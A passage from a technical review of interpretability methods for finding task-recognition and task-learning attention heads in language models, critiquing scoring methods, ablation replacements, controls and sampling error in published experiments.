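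The randomness assumption also conflicts with the reason for using a subspace. Yang and colleagues want a score that captures the meaning of the task and not just the chosen label words, so that heads found with "positive" and "negative" would also serve for "favourable" and "unfavourable". That works if related words have unembeddings in a common subspace. But then the plane for "good" and "bad" lies closer to the task subspace than a random plane would, and the theorem cannot rule out that the head's output fits that plane better than the task subspace.

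Yang and colleagues tested whether related words share a subspace. They took 18 sentiment words and projected each one's unembedding onto the span of the other 17. In all six models they studied, these projections were significantly longer than projections onto the span of 17 random tokens. This shows that sentiment words cluster, but the span of 17 words has 17 dimensions, while the task subspace of a sentiment dataset has two. So much of the unembedding of "favourable" could lie in the larger space and little in the plane spanned by "positive" and "negative".

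A more direct test supports them. They chose TR heads using the labels "positive" and "negative", switched the demonstrations to "favourable" and "unfavourable", and removed the top 10%. In five of the six models, removing these heads did more damage than removing heads chosen by the older method that TSLA is meant to replace.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution, the older method, takes the dot product of a head's output with a token's unembedding to get the head's direct contribution to that token's logit. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, to find out how the model turns knowledge of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. They also used attention patterns and activation patching, which replaces a component's output with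 its output on another prompt. With these methods, they found a small set of heads and MLPs, including a group they called "correct letter" heads.

As Yang and colleagues describe the method, the TR heads are those that add most to the labels' logits in total, and the TL heads are those that add most to the correct label's logit:

$$D_{\text{TR}}(a) = \sum_{y \in \mathbb{Y}} a \cdot w_y \qquad\qquad D_{\text{TL}}(a) = a \cdot w_{y^*}$$

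One of their two objections is that the scores depend on the particular label words. This hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, because the labels are always A, B, C and D, but in other tasks the experimenter picks them. Lieberum and colleagues had a related difficulty. When they randomised the answer labels, their account of what the "correct letter" heads represent explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

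The other objection is that $D_{\text{TL}}$ leaves out the competing labels. In the toy case, (3, 3, 0) looks like a good TL head because it adds 3 to the correct label's logit, but it also adds 3 to the wrong label's logit, so it cannot affect the choice between them. Its TSLA score for task learning is correctly 0.

The results on Llama3-8B support this. The TL heads identified by direct logit attribution overlap strongly with the TR heads identified by the same method and with those identified by TSLA. Removing these TL heads does not reduce accuracy to the level of guessing among the labels, so Yang and colleagues conclude that direct logit attribution failed to find the real TL heads.

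The overlap is good evidence for that conclusion, since a method meant to find two groups found nearly the same group twice. The argument from ablation is weaker. If an experimenter rejects one scoring method because ablation did not give the predicted result, and keeps another because it did, the result is no longer a fully independent test of the prediction. There may also be no group of 30 heads that carries task learning, in which case a method that found no such group would be correct.

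Direct logit attribution has the advantage over TSLA of keeping the sign and size of a head's contribution. In the toy case, it gives −6 to the head that suppresses both labels, while TSLA gives that head a high TR score. To combine the benefits of both methods, an experimenter could rank heads for recognition by their average contribution to all the labels' logits, minus their contribution to the logits of a sample of other tokens. They could rank heads for learning by the undivided logit gap. These two scores would follow the definitions of the two functions more closely than either existing pair does.

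### Induction scores and function-vector scores

TSLA and direct logit attribution measure what a head writes to the logits, while induction scores measure where it attends. Yin and Steinhardt measure how strongly a head attends from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, averaged over 1,000 random sequences of 50 tokens, each shown twice. Because the tokens are random, a head can score well only by matching the current token with its earlier occurrence.

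Yang and colleagues use a looser definition. Their induction score is a head's total attention from the final colon of an ordinary prompt to the labels in the demonstrations. A true induction head would attend to these labels, but so would a head that attends to sentiment words wherever they occur. Neither version of the score measures whether the head copies what it attends to, though Olsson and colleagues include copying in their definition.

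Function-vector scores measure what a head does to the answer. Following Todd and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt first compute $\bar{a}^t$, the head's average output over normal prompts for task $t$. They then shuffle the answers among the demonstrations of a prompt to get a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, and run the model on it twice, once as it is and once with $\bar{a}^t$ in place of the head's output. The score is the increase in the model's output $f$ for the correct answer $y$:

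$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

This is an intervention, so it includes effects that pass through later heads and MLPs. TSLA leaves these out, which could be a serious problem for task learning. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, by Yang, Cho, Inoue and Yiqiao Zhong, describes two stages in how a model classifies a query. In early layers, heads that attend to the previous token make the hidden states of queries with different labels easier to tell apart. In later layers, the hidden states align with the labels' unembeddings. A head that matters at the first stage may write nothing along the label directions, in which case TSLA would miss it even though the choice of label depends on it.

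Function-vector scores don't distinguish task recognition from task learning. They measure only a head's effect on the correct answer, so in a classification task a head can score well either by making all the labels more likely or by raising the correct label above the others.

### How far the lists overlap

Yang and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. For two random lists of 3% of the heads, the expected value is 0.0152, or roughly one shared head in Llama3-8B. TR heads and induction heads overlap far more than this, and much more than TL heads overlap with either group. Heads in the top 10% by induction score rank on average at about the top 20% by TR score, but only at about the top 50% by TL score, as random heads would.

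Yang and colleagues assign induction heads mainly to recognition because of this contrast. They also see a parallel with Yin and Steinhardt, whom they credit with finding a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two scores were correlated, but that the top 2% of heads by each score had little overlap, with none in common in seven of their 12 models and 5–15% shared in the others. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores, and induction heads were about as high for function-vector scores.

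This correlation affected the results of removing heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept any head in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones, so the heads that scored high on both measures had caused most of the original effect.

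The same check would help with TR heads and induction heads. If removing induction heads disrupts task recognition, the reason may be that many of them are also TR heads. Separately removing induction heads with low TR scores and TR heads with low induction scores would show which property is associated with the disruption.

### What the chosen heads attend to

On average, the top TR heads attend more to the demonstration labels than TL heads or random heads do. TL heads attend mostly to the query. Yang and colleagues found this in all six models, and plots of the single best head of each kind on ten film reviews show a similar pattern.

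Yang and colleagues define their induction score as attention to the labels in the demonstrations, so their finding about what TR heads attend to adds little to the overlap between TR heads and induction heads. The overlap is still informative because the TR score measures a head's output, and its formula does not require a head that writes along the label directions to attend to the labels.

The pattern in TL heads is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues interpret it as the heads extracting the query's meaning to match it to a label. But a head that relied only on the prior mapping could show the same pattern and would also get a high TL score. Earlier heads may also have carried information from the demonstrations to the query's tokens, where the TL heads picked it up. Attention patterns are not enough to distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter would have to change the demonstrations.

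### Stability across datasets

A head that handles recognition in general should appear on the TR list for many tasks. Yang and colleagues compared the lists for all 21 pairs of their seven datasets and found that TR heads were largely consistent, while TL heads varied widely. They conclude that datasets share TR heads for recognising label sets, and that TL heads specialise in the mappings of particular datasets.

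They give exact figures for a separate experiment in which each prompt combined two tasks, naming a country's capital and giving an adjective's antonym.

| | TR heads | TL heads |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard coefficient between the two tasks' lists | 0.342 | 0.186 |
| Rank correlation of scores over all heads | 0.84 | 0.30 |

A Jaccard coefficient of 0.342 means that the two TR lists shared about 51% of their heads, and 0.186 means that the two TL lists shared about 31%. Two random lists would share 3% of their heads if each held 3% of all heads, and 10% if each held 10%. TL heads are therefore less general than TR heads, but far from entirely specific to one task.

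Another possible explanation for the stability of the TR heads is that they write long vectors. A long vector tends to have a long projection onto any plane, including one unrelated to the task. Since the TR score does not correct for the length of the output, the same heads could top the list for every dataset. The TL score is not affected in this way because it divides out length. To distinguish generality from output length, one could divide the TR score by $\lVert a \rVert$, which gives the ratio that matters in Theorem 1, and compute the score for pairs of unrelated words. If the ranking for "carpet" and "seventeen" resembled the ranking for "positive" and "negative", the TR heads would not be specific to recognition.

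### Circular selection

TSLA selects heads because they contribute to the labels' logits. Removing these heads should change those logits, so the ablation results may only repeat what the selection already guaranteed.

Suppose the final logits are 9 for "positive" (the correct label), 8 for "negative" and 7 for "the". If we remove a head that added (3, 3, 0) to these logits and nothing else changes, they become 6, 5 and 7. The model outputs "the", but still ranks "positive" above "negative" by the same margin. If we remove a head that added (1, −1, 0), the logits become 8, 9 and 7, and the model outputs "negative", which is wrong but still a label. Subtraction alone can therefore produce a double dissociation between outputting a label and ranking the labels correctly, provided the experimenter chose the heads for these properties and their contributions are large enough.

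Removing the TR heads therefore unsurprisingly lowers the labels' logits, and with them the TR ratio. The drop does show that the heads on the list that promote the labels outweigh any that suppress them, which we could not learn from the score. It would be more informative to know whether the model still chooses correctly among the labels. We can't infer this from how the heads were selected, because a TR head may also contribute to the gap and later components may need its output.

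For the TL heads, the selection makes it likely that accuracy will fall while the TR ratio changes little, since a high TL score requires a head to contribute much more to the gap than to the label set as a whole. The size of the fall is still informative, because a list chosen without regard to the size of each head's contribution might have had no effect, and accuracy can fall to chance only if nothing else in the model supplies the mapping.

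To measure how much of an ablation result the selection guarantees, an experimenter can subtract the chosen heads' outputs from the final hidden state and compute the logits directly, without rerunning the later layers. If the real ablation gives the same result, it adds little information beyond the scores used to select the heads. Any difference between the two results reflects how the rest of the model depends on those heads.

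Yang and colleagues chose TR heads on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative", and removed them while the model worked on other datasets. In the three Llama models, the TR ratio fell to near zero on RTE, whose labels are "true" and "false". This result avoids the most direct form of circularity, because the heads' projections onto "positive" and "negative" don't by themselves imply it. It is consistent with general recognition heads, but also with heads that produce large outputs whatever the task.

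Even a result with no circularity would not show where recognition takes place. A head that computes the label set and a head that passes on a label set computed in earlier layers can write the same vector at the final token, and TSLA then gives them the same score.

### Selection on held-out prompts

Choosing and testing the heads on the same prompts is also circular. Some heads will look good on a set of prompts by luck, and testing them on those prompts would wrongly count that luck in their favour.

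The TL score has this problem because small, erratic heads can rank at the top. For example, suppose a two-label task has perpendicular unembeddings of length 1, and some heads' projected outputs point in a random direction on every prompt. Over 50 prompts, these heads' average TL scores would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the top 3% would score above 0.27. That is well below the maximum of 1.41, but more than half of what the useful head (4, 2, 0) scores in the toy case.

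Yang and colleagues score heads on the first 50 queries of each dataset and evaluate ablations on the first 1,000 test examples, or on validation examples where test labels are not available. By the paper's description, the queries come from the same test or validation sets, so the 50 queries are also among the evaluation examples. In a dataset with 1,000 examples, this overlap cannot explain much of the drop in accuracy. Even if an ablation changed the model's answers to all 50 queries and no others, accuracy would move by at most five percentage points, and removing the TL heads lowered it by about 30%.

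Using the same examples to choose the heads and to test them is a bigger problem for small datasets. The standard release of CB, one of the seven datasets, has 56 labelled validation examples and no public test labels. If Yang and colleagues used that release, 50 of the 56 examples were used for both steps. CB counts for a seventh of every average. Scoring the heads on training examples instead would remove the problem with no downside.

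Yin and Steinhardt use a stricter test that holds out whole tasks. They computed the function-vector scores for their ablations on 26 tasks and measured the effects on 19 others. This would suit TR heads, which are supposed to work for any label set. It would be too strict for TL heads if they specialise in particular mappings, because they would then be expected to fail on new tasks. The fair test for TL heads is new prompts from the same dataset.

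## Removing a head: replacement values, scope and controls

After choosing which heads to test, an experimenter has to decide what removing a head means. Later layers compute with whatever stands in place of the head's output, so every ablation is a replacement, even if the replacement is a vector of zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions and the set of components. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

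The replacement value matters most for testing TR and TL heads, because it can determine which of the two functions a head appears to serve.

### The usual replacements

Let $a(x)$ be a head's output on prompt $x$. These are the main options, with the names that Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give them:

| Ablation | What replaces $a(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
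| Mean | The head's average output over many prompts |
| Resample | The head's output on another prompt, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | The head's output on an edited copy of $x$ |
| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least harm |

Zero ablation deletes everything the head adds. Mean and resample ablation remove information that varies across the prompts but preserve information that is constant across them, as Miller and colleagues point out. Counterfactual ablation deletes only what the edit to the prompt changed.

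For optimal ablation, the experimenter searches for the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid a(x) := a),\ M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction departs from it. Li and Janson start from the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. If the search succeeds, no replacement that ignores the current prompt can do less damage on average. The damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value.

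### Damage that does not come from lost information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a head's output can harm a model: deletion, which removes information that the head carried about the prompt, and "spoofing", which inserts misleading information. For example, if a head's output on a negative review replaces its output on a positive one, later layers receive evidence of a negative review from this head and of a positive review from other heads. Such a conflict may never have arisen in training, so the model's response to it may reveal little about what the head normally does.

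They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated one attention head or MLP at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. They therefore attribute most of the damage from the three older methods to spoofing.

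The choice of method can also change which head appears to matter. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how ablating single heads changes the strength of particular features inside a model. Zeroing head 3's output weakened one feature by 57%, but replacing the output with its mean strengthened the feature by 7%. For head 6 and a different feature, both methods produced a drop of about 30%. The post's explanation for the disagreement is that the model never encountered a head output of exactly zero in training. This is one informal experiment, but it shows why a result deserves more trust when both methods produce it.

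Zeroing heads does not always disrupt a model, however. For *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho, Inoue and Zhong zeroed 10% of the heads in Llama2-70B:

| Heads zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.57% |
| Random heads | 79.13% |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% |
| Induction heads | 2.50% |

The model evidently still worked with hundreds of random heads zeroed. This does not show that zero ablation is a fair test of the other two groups, because their outputs may be much larger than those of random heads. Zeroing them would then disturb the model more.

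Replacements that add noise cause similar trouble. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran ablation in reverse by corrupting a prompt, then restoring one component's output from the clean prompt to measure how much of the right answer returned. When they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to a word's embedding, they identified different heads as important than when they swapped the word for a similar one. With noise, a head that earlier work had found to help with the task appeared to hurt it, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model outside its normal range of internal states, and they recommend swapping words instead. For TR and TL heads, that means taking replacements from readable prompts with different labels or queries.

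### How the replacement can decide the result

Every prompt in a dataset uses the same label set, but the correct label changes with the query. Replacing a head's output with its average over the dataset therefore keeps the recognition signal and mainly removes what the head contributes to choosing the correct label.

Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of "positive" and 2 to that of "negative" on every positive review, and the reverse on every negative review. The query is a positive review, and the rest of the model gives 5 to each label and 6 to "the". If nothing else changes, the replacement alone determines the kind of error:

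| Replacement | "positive" | "negative" | "the" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 6 | "positive" |
| Zero | 5 | 5 | 6 | "the" |
| Average over the dataset, half of it positive | 8 | 8 | 6 | Either label |
| Output on a negative review | 7 | 9 | 6 | "negative" |

The same head looks like a task recognition (TR) head under zero ablation, because the model stops answering with a label, but like a task learning (TL) head when the dataset average replaces its output, because the model still answers with a label but picks the label at chance.

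Replacing a head's output with its dataset average would fail completely for a head that only does recognition. If the head adds 3 to both labels' scores on every prompt, its average output is the same as its normal output, so the ablation changes nothing. An experimenter who relied on this method would conclude that the head had no function.

Optimal ablation has the same problem if the experimenter fits the constant on a single dataset, because the constant that harms performance least there still promotes that dataset's labels. Li and Janson want to measure how much information a component gives the model about the current prompt, so they have no reason to count the loss of a signal that is the same for every prompt. A test of recognition, however, needs to measure that signal. Fitting the constant on a mixture of tasks with different labels would solve the problem, since no single constant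 could then convey which label set is in use.

The average also depends on the proportion of prompts with each correct label. If 70% of the reviews are positive, the head in the example has an average output of (3.4, 2.6), which still favours "positive". Averaging over equal numbers of prompts for each correct label removes this bias.

### Matching the source to the function

The table below lists the predicted effect of each source when a head carries the relevant signal. These predictions are reasoned from the definitions of the two functions, not taken from experiments.

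| Source of the replacement | What it preserves | What it should disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Same labels and mapping, another query | Label set | Learning |
| Same labels and query, swapped mapping | Label set and any preference from the prior mapping | Learning from the demonstrations |
| Same query, other labels | Content of the query | Recognition, and the choice among the original labels |
| Average over the same dataset | Label set | Learning |
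| Average over tasks with other labels | General habits, such as giving a one-word answer | Both |
| Zero | Nothing | Both, and anything else the head always supplies |

For the first source, the other query should have a different correct label. In a balanced two-label dataset, half of randomly drawn queries would have the same correct label as the original, and the head outputs taken from them might support the right answer. If the labels always differ and the heads largely determine the choice, forced-choice accuracy ($F$) should fall below chance. A fall below chance is more informative than a fall to chance, which general damage could also cause.

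A high TL score can reflect reliance on either the demonstrations or the prior mapping, and the swapped mapping separates the two. If the demonstrations label good films "negative" and bad films "positive", a head that relies on the demonstrations should reverse its preference between the labels. A head that relies on the prior mapping should output much the same vector as before, so substituting its output from the swapped prompt should have little effect.

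Changing the label words in the source prompt affects both task recognition (TR) and task learning (TL). If the source prompt uses "0" and "1" in place of "negative" and "positive", a TR head's output on that prompt should promote the digits, which removes its support for the original labels. A TL head's output should promote "1" over "0", so it no longer helps the model choose between "positive" and "negative". Any difference between the effects on recognition and learning therefore has to come from which heads are replaced.

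The tasks for an average over other labels need to be chosen carefully. SNLI, CB and RTE, three of the datasets that Yang and colleagues use, all have "true" and "false" among their labels, so averaging over two of them would preserve part of the label signal for the third. An average over only a few tasks might also cause spoofing by pushing the model towards those tasks' labels.

Each group of heads must receive the same replacements. If an experimenter used an average over other tasks for the TR heads and an average over the same dataset for the TL heads, the head in the worked example would produce a double dissociation by itself. Applying both averages to both groups avoids this and yields a sharper prediction:

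| Heads replaced | Average over the same dataset | Average over tasks with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only recognition | No effect | TR ratio falls |
| Only learning | $F$ falls | $F$ falls |
| Both functions in each head | $F$ falls | TR ratio and $F$ fall |

If replacing the TR heads' outputs with the same-dataset average still lowers $F$, those heads contribute to the choice among labels as well as to recognition. This would count against specialisation, no matter how low the TR ratio fell under the other average.

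### Which positions to alter

TSLA scores a head by its output at the final token. Replacing the output only at that token tests the contribution that was scored, along with the later effects of removing it.

Replacing a head's output at every position tests more than its effect at the final token, because a head can do different work at different places in the prompt. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* summarises a common account of in-context learning in which previous-token heads gather information at the demonstration labels and induction heads later copy it to the query. If a head with a high TL score also gathered information at the labels, removing it everywhere could lower $F$ because the label positions would lack information that other heads use. The result would show that the head mattered to task learning, but not that its output at the final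 token did.

Replacing outputs at every position is also harder because prompts differ in length, so token 40 may be a label in one prompt and part of a review in another. Li and Janson note that counterfactual ablation depends heavily on the original and edited prompts having the same tokens at nearly all positions. Swapping one single-token label for another keeps the positions aligned. When replacing outputs with averages, an experimenter can compute separate means for the labels, the colons and the review text. These steps are unnecessary if the experimenter replaces the output only at the final token.

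A still narrower test changes only what the final step receives from the head, while later layers still receive the head's original output. This measures the head's direct effect on the logits, which one can also find by subtraction. Miller and colleagues call this kind of intervention edge ablation because it alters a single connection in the model.

### One head or a whole set

Three per cent of Llama3-8B's 1,024 heads is about 31. Removing 31 heads together can give a different result from removing each one separately and adding up the effects. Suppose the labels lead all other tokens by 3 logits, and two heads each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers with a label. Removing both puts the labels 1 logit behind, so testing the heads one at a time would miss their joint role in recognition.

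The effects of heads can also cancel out. If one head adds 2 to the lead and another subtracts 2, removing either changes the lead, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A null result for a set of heads can therefore hide opposing contributions, which is a particular risk for TR heads because the TR score ignores sign.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this dependence between heads by adjusting all of them at once. The method multiplies each head's output by a number, its gate, and fits the gates so that the model predicts the next token well on a given task. The fitted gates preserve the outputs of heads that help with the task and suppress those of heads that interfere. One could adapt the method by fitting one set of gates to keep answers inside the label set and another to preserve the ranking of the labels. If the two sets of gates preserved largely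 separate heads, that would support specialisation without relying on TSLA.

In resample ablation of a set of 31 heads, all the replacement outputs should come from the same source prompt. Taking each from a different prompt would combine outputs that the model never produces together.

### The ablation behind the published results

In their account of the experiment, Yang and colleagues do not state what they substituted for the heads' outputs or at which token positions. Their conference slides also omit these details, so anyone repeating the test should check the code they released on GitHub, in the repository Localizing_TR_TL.

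Yang and colleagues most likely used zero ablation. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, an earlier paper that shares three of its four authors with theirs, set head outputs to zero. The results also count against replacing the outputs with an average over the same dataset, because that average would have preserved any constant push towards the labels, yet the TR ratio fell to about 20% when they removed the TR heads.

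It is harder to infer the token positions at which the earlier paper ablates heads. Its ablation formula covers what a head adds to the query's hidden state, which the paper takes from the final token, so the ablation may apply only there. But the paper describes the experiment only as setting the outputs to zero, which could mean at every position.

If the later experiments did replace the TR heads' outputs with zeros, the fall in the TR ratio includes the effect of losing anything those heads supply on every prompt, whether or not it concerns the labels. Repeating the ablation with the heads' average outputs over tasks with other labels would show how much of the fall remains when the model keeps that general contribution.

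### Matched random heads

As a control, Yang and colleagues removed a random 3% of heads that were on neither the TR nor the TL list. This matches the number of heads removed, but not their depth or the size of their outputs.

Depth matters because a change in an early layer passes through more of the model. Yang and colleagues found that TR heads lie significantly deeper than TL heads, so no single random set can match the depth of both groups. In a separate experiment, they matched depth by removing the top three TR or TL heads in every layer and comparing the effect with that of removing three random heads per layer. Removing the random heads made a negligible difference, but the experiment measured changes in hidden states, not in the model's answers.

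Size matters because the TR score favours heads with long output vectors. Removing 31 such heads could do more damage than removing 31 typical heads even if recognition had nothing to do with it. The quantity to match is the size of the disturbance,

$$\lVert a(x) - r \rVert_2$$

where $r$ is the replacement. With zero ablation, this is the length of the head's output. With an average, it is the distance from the head's usual output, so a head that writes a long but constant vector barely disturbs the model.

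For each selected head, the experimenter can pick a head from the same layer that is on neither list and has about the same average disturbance. If that layer has no such head, a neighbouring layer may have one. If the disturbance from a group of TR heads is so unusual in size that no good match exists, the experimenter should report the remaining gap.

One random set is not enough to show how much damage random removal can do. If 20 of the 1,024 heads were crucial to a task, a random set of 31 would miss all 20 about 54% of the time. With 19 matched random sets, the experimenter can test whether removing the selected heads does more damage than removing any of the matched sets. If the selected heads were no different from the matched ones, removing them would do the most damage one time in 20 by chance.

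Removing heads chosen by a rival scoring method is a more demanding control than removing random heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses this control to test heads that find information in a long text when the question and the text share few words. Its method scores each head by how much the head's output contributes to the answer token's logit, much as direct logit attribution does. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the outputs of the top 50 heads with their means reduced the score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000. Replacing 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method reduced it to 0.292.

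The same paper also tested two unrelated abilities, factual recall and arithmetic reasoning. Both stayed at their baseline, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the collapse. A test of TR heads could include a similar check, such as how well the ablated model predicts ordinary text. Somewhat worse predictions would be compatible with a role in recognition, but a large decline would suggest that the heads do something much broader.

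### Sampling error

With $n$ test prompts and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 prompts at 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 3 points each way. For only 56 examples, as in CB's validation set, the standard error is 6.7 points and the interval extends about 13 points each way. The same formula applies to the TR ratio and to $F$.

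A small dataset can contribute most of the sampling error in an average across datasets. If six datasets had 1,000 examples each, CB had 56, and accuracy were 50% on all seven, the standard error of the average would be about 1.1 percentage points. CB would account for three quarters of the variance.

Comparing the intact and ablated models on the same prompts is more precise than treating them as separate samples. If $b$ answers change from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, accuracy falls by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

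$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If an ablation makes 60 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 4 points. The standard error of the drop is 0.9 points, whereas the formula for separate samples would give about 2.2 points near 50% accuracy. The 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points. Because that interval extends above five points, an experimenter who had set a five-point tolerance could not claim that the ablation left accuracy intact, even though the measured drop is within the tolerance.

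These formulas account only for error from the choice of queries. A different set of eight demonstrations could change the results for many queries at once, so the experiment needs repeating with several demonstration sets. Variation between random head sets is a third source of error, and running more test prompts does not reduce it.

### A procedure

1. Score the heads on training prompts. Fix the TR list, the TL list, the predictions and the largest drop that will count as no damage.
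2. Compute each head's average output at the final token over training prompts from the same dataset, with equal numbers for each correct label. Compute a second average over many tasks that share no labels with that dataset.
3. Replace the TR heads' outputs at the final token with the first average, then with the second. Do the same for the TL heads, and for both groups together.
4. Repeat with zeros and with outputs from prompts that have a swapped mapping. Treat an effect that appears only with zeros as a possible artefact.
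5. For every test prompt, save the logits of all the labels and the highest logit outside the label set. Compute the TR ratio, $F$ and the two margins for each dataset separately.
6. Run at least 19 random sets for each list, matched for number, layer and size of disturbance.
7. Measure how well each ablated model predicts ordinary text.
8. Repeat the main comparisons with several sets of demonstrations, and then with replacements at every position.
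9. Report paired confidence intervals for the changes from the intact model, alongside the full range of results from the random sets.

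## What removing the heads and adding their outputs back has shown

Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of TR heads, and separately the top 3% of TL heads, from six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters: Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B. Each prompt had eight demonstrations. On seven datasets, the models classified film reviews by sentiment (SST-2 and MR), sentences by whether they are subjective (SUBJ), questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), and pairs of statements by whether one follows from the other (SNLI, RTE and CB).

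On Llama3-8B, averaged over the datasets, removing the TR heads lowered the TR ratio from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the TL heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the TR ratio by only about 10%. The other five models showed the same pattern.

The TL result is close to the prediction for separate control. The 30% fall could mean percentage points or a proportion of the original accuracy. If the intact model was right 70% of the time, a fall of 30 points would bring it to 40%, about the average chance level of 40.48%. A proportional fall would leave it at 49%, so the model would keep some ability to choose between the labels. In either case, the damage is mainly to that ability. With an accuracy of 0.40 and a TR ratio of 0.90, forced-choice accuracy ($F$) must lie between 0.40 and 0.50, well below the intact 0.70.

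The ten-point fall in the TR ratio is harder to interpret. It exceeds a five-point tolerance for "no damage", but removing any 3% of heads might lower the ratio somewhat. Yang and colleagues plot the effect of removing random heads but give no figure. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, give figures for the same model on pattern-recognition tasks. Removing a random 3% of heads typically lowered accuracy by about five points, and by at most 12.7. The tasks and the measure differ, but a ten-point fall need not reflect anything specific to the TL heads. A 30-point fall probably does reflect something specific to them.

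### Did the choice among the labels survive?

Separate control also requires that a model without its TR heads still rank the labels correctly. Yang and colleagues give round numbers for the fall in the TR ratio, but for accuracy they say only, in an appendix, that removing the TR heads drives it "close to zero".

This allows a rough test with accuracy within the label set ($A/R$). The table shows what accuracy to expect at a TR ratio of 20%, again assuming an intact accuracy of 70%:

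| How the model chooses when it answers with a label | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| As accurately as before | 14% |
| By guessing, with answers inside the set equally common on all datasets | 8% |
| By guessing, with answers inside the set only on TREC and SNLI | 5% |

The last row allows for differences between datasets. If the model answered inside the label set on 80% of TREC prompts, 60% of SNLI prompts and none of the others, the average TR ratio would be 20%. TREC has six labels and SNLI has three, so guessing would succeed at a rate below the overall chance level.

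"Close to zero" fits guessing better than an intact choice. Taken literally, the appendix therefore counts against separate control, because the TR heads would be helping to choose the label as well as to recognize the task. But the phrase is weak evidence, and $A/R$ covers only the fifth of prompts on which the model still answered with a label. With an accuracy of 0.05 and a TR ratio of 0.20, $F$ could be anything from 0.05 to 0.85.

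Comparing, for each dataset, $F$ after removing the TR heads with $F$ after removing the TL heads would settle the matter. The experiment already produces the logits needed to compute both values.

Yang and colleagues come close to answering the question. They removed the top three TR or TL heads from every layer, then measured how well the hidden states aligned with the task subspace and how large the logit gap was between the correct label and the rest. The hidden states failed to align with the subspace without the TR heads, and the logit gap collapsed without the TL heads. These results show each ablation's effect on the property it should affect, but the important result for separate control is the logit gap without the TR heads.

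### Changing the number of heads and the dataset

The contrast does not seem to result from the choice of 3%. Yang and colleagues varied the proportion of heads removed between 1% and 10%, in steps of one percentage point (about ten heads in Llama3-8B). In these tests, removing TL heads reduced accuracy but left the TR ratio largely unchanged, while removing TR heads reduced both.

They conclude that heads at different ranks make additive contributions and that no small group dominates. The sweep is weaker evidence for this because its results are averaged over seven datasets. The average would also change gradually if each dataset depended on a few heads whose ranks differed between datasets. Separate curves for each dataset would show whether accuracy falls smoothly or in jumps.

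When Yang and colleagues removed task recognition (TR) heads chosen on SST-2, performance suffered more on some of the other six datasets than on others. In the three Llama models, accuracy and the TR ratio fell to near zero on RTE, CB and MR, and fell less on TREC and SNLI. The two Qwen models showed a similar pattern with smaller drops. In Yi-34B, removing the heads disrupted performance on SNLI instead of MR.

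MR shares its labels and prompt template with SST-2, so the collapse on MR in the Llama models is hardly evidence of transfer. RTE and CB are better evidence, since their labels are words like "true" and "false". In Yi-34B, however, heads chosen for writing "positive" and "negative" on film reviews mattered less on another set of film reviews than on statements to judge as "true", "maybe" or "false", which is puzzling because the two sets of reviews have the same labels.

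In the Llama models, removing the TR heads identified on SST-2 did much more harm on CB than on SNLI, although the two datasets share the same three labels and template. If these heads only identified the label set, removing them should harm both about equally. The difference must come from something else, such as the texts, the model's confidence before the ablation, or the small size of CB. So the TR heads are not specific to SST-2, but recognising the label set does not fully explain why removing them harms some tasks more than others.

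### Two tasks in one prompt

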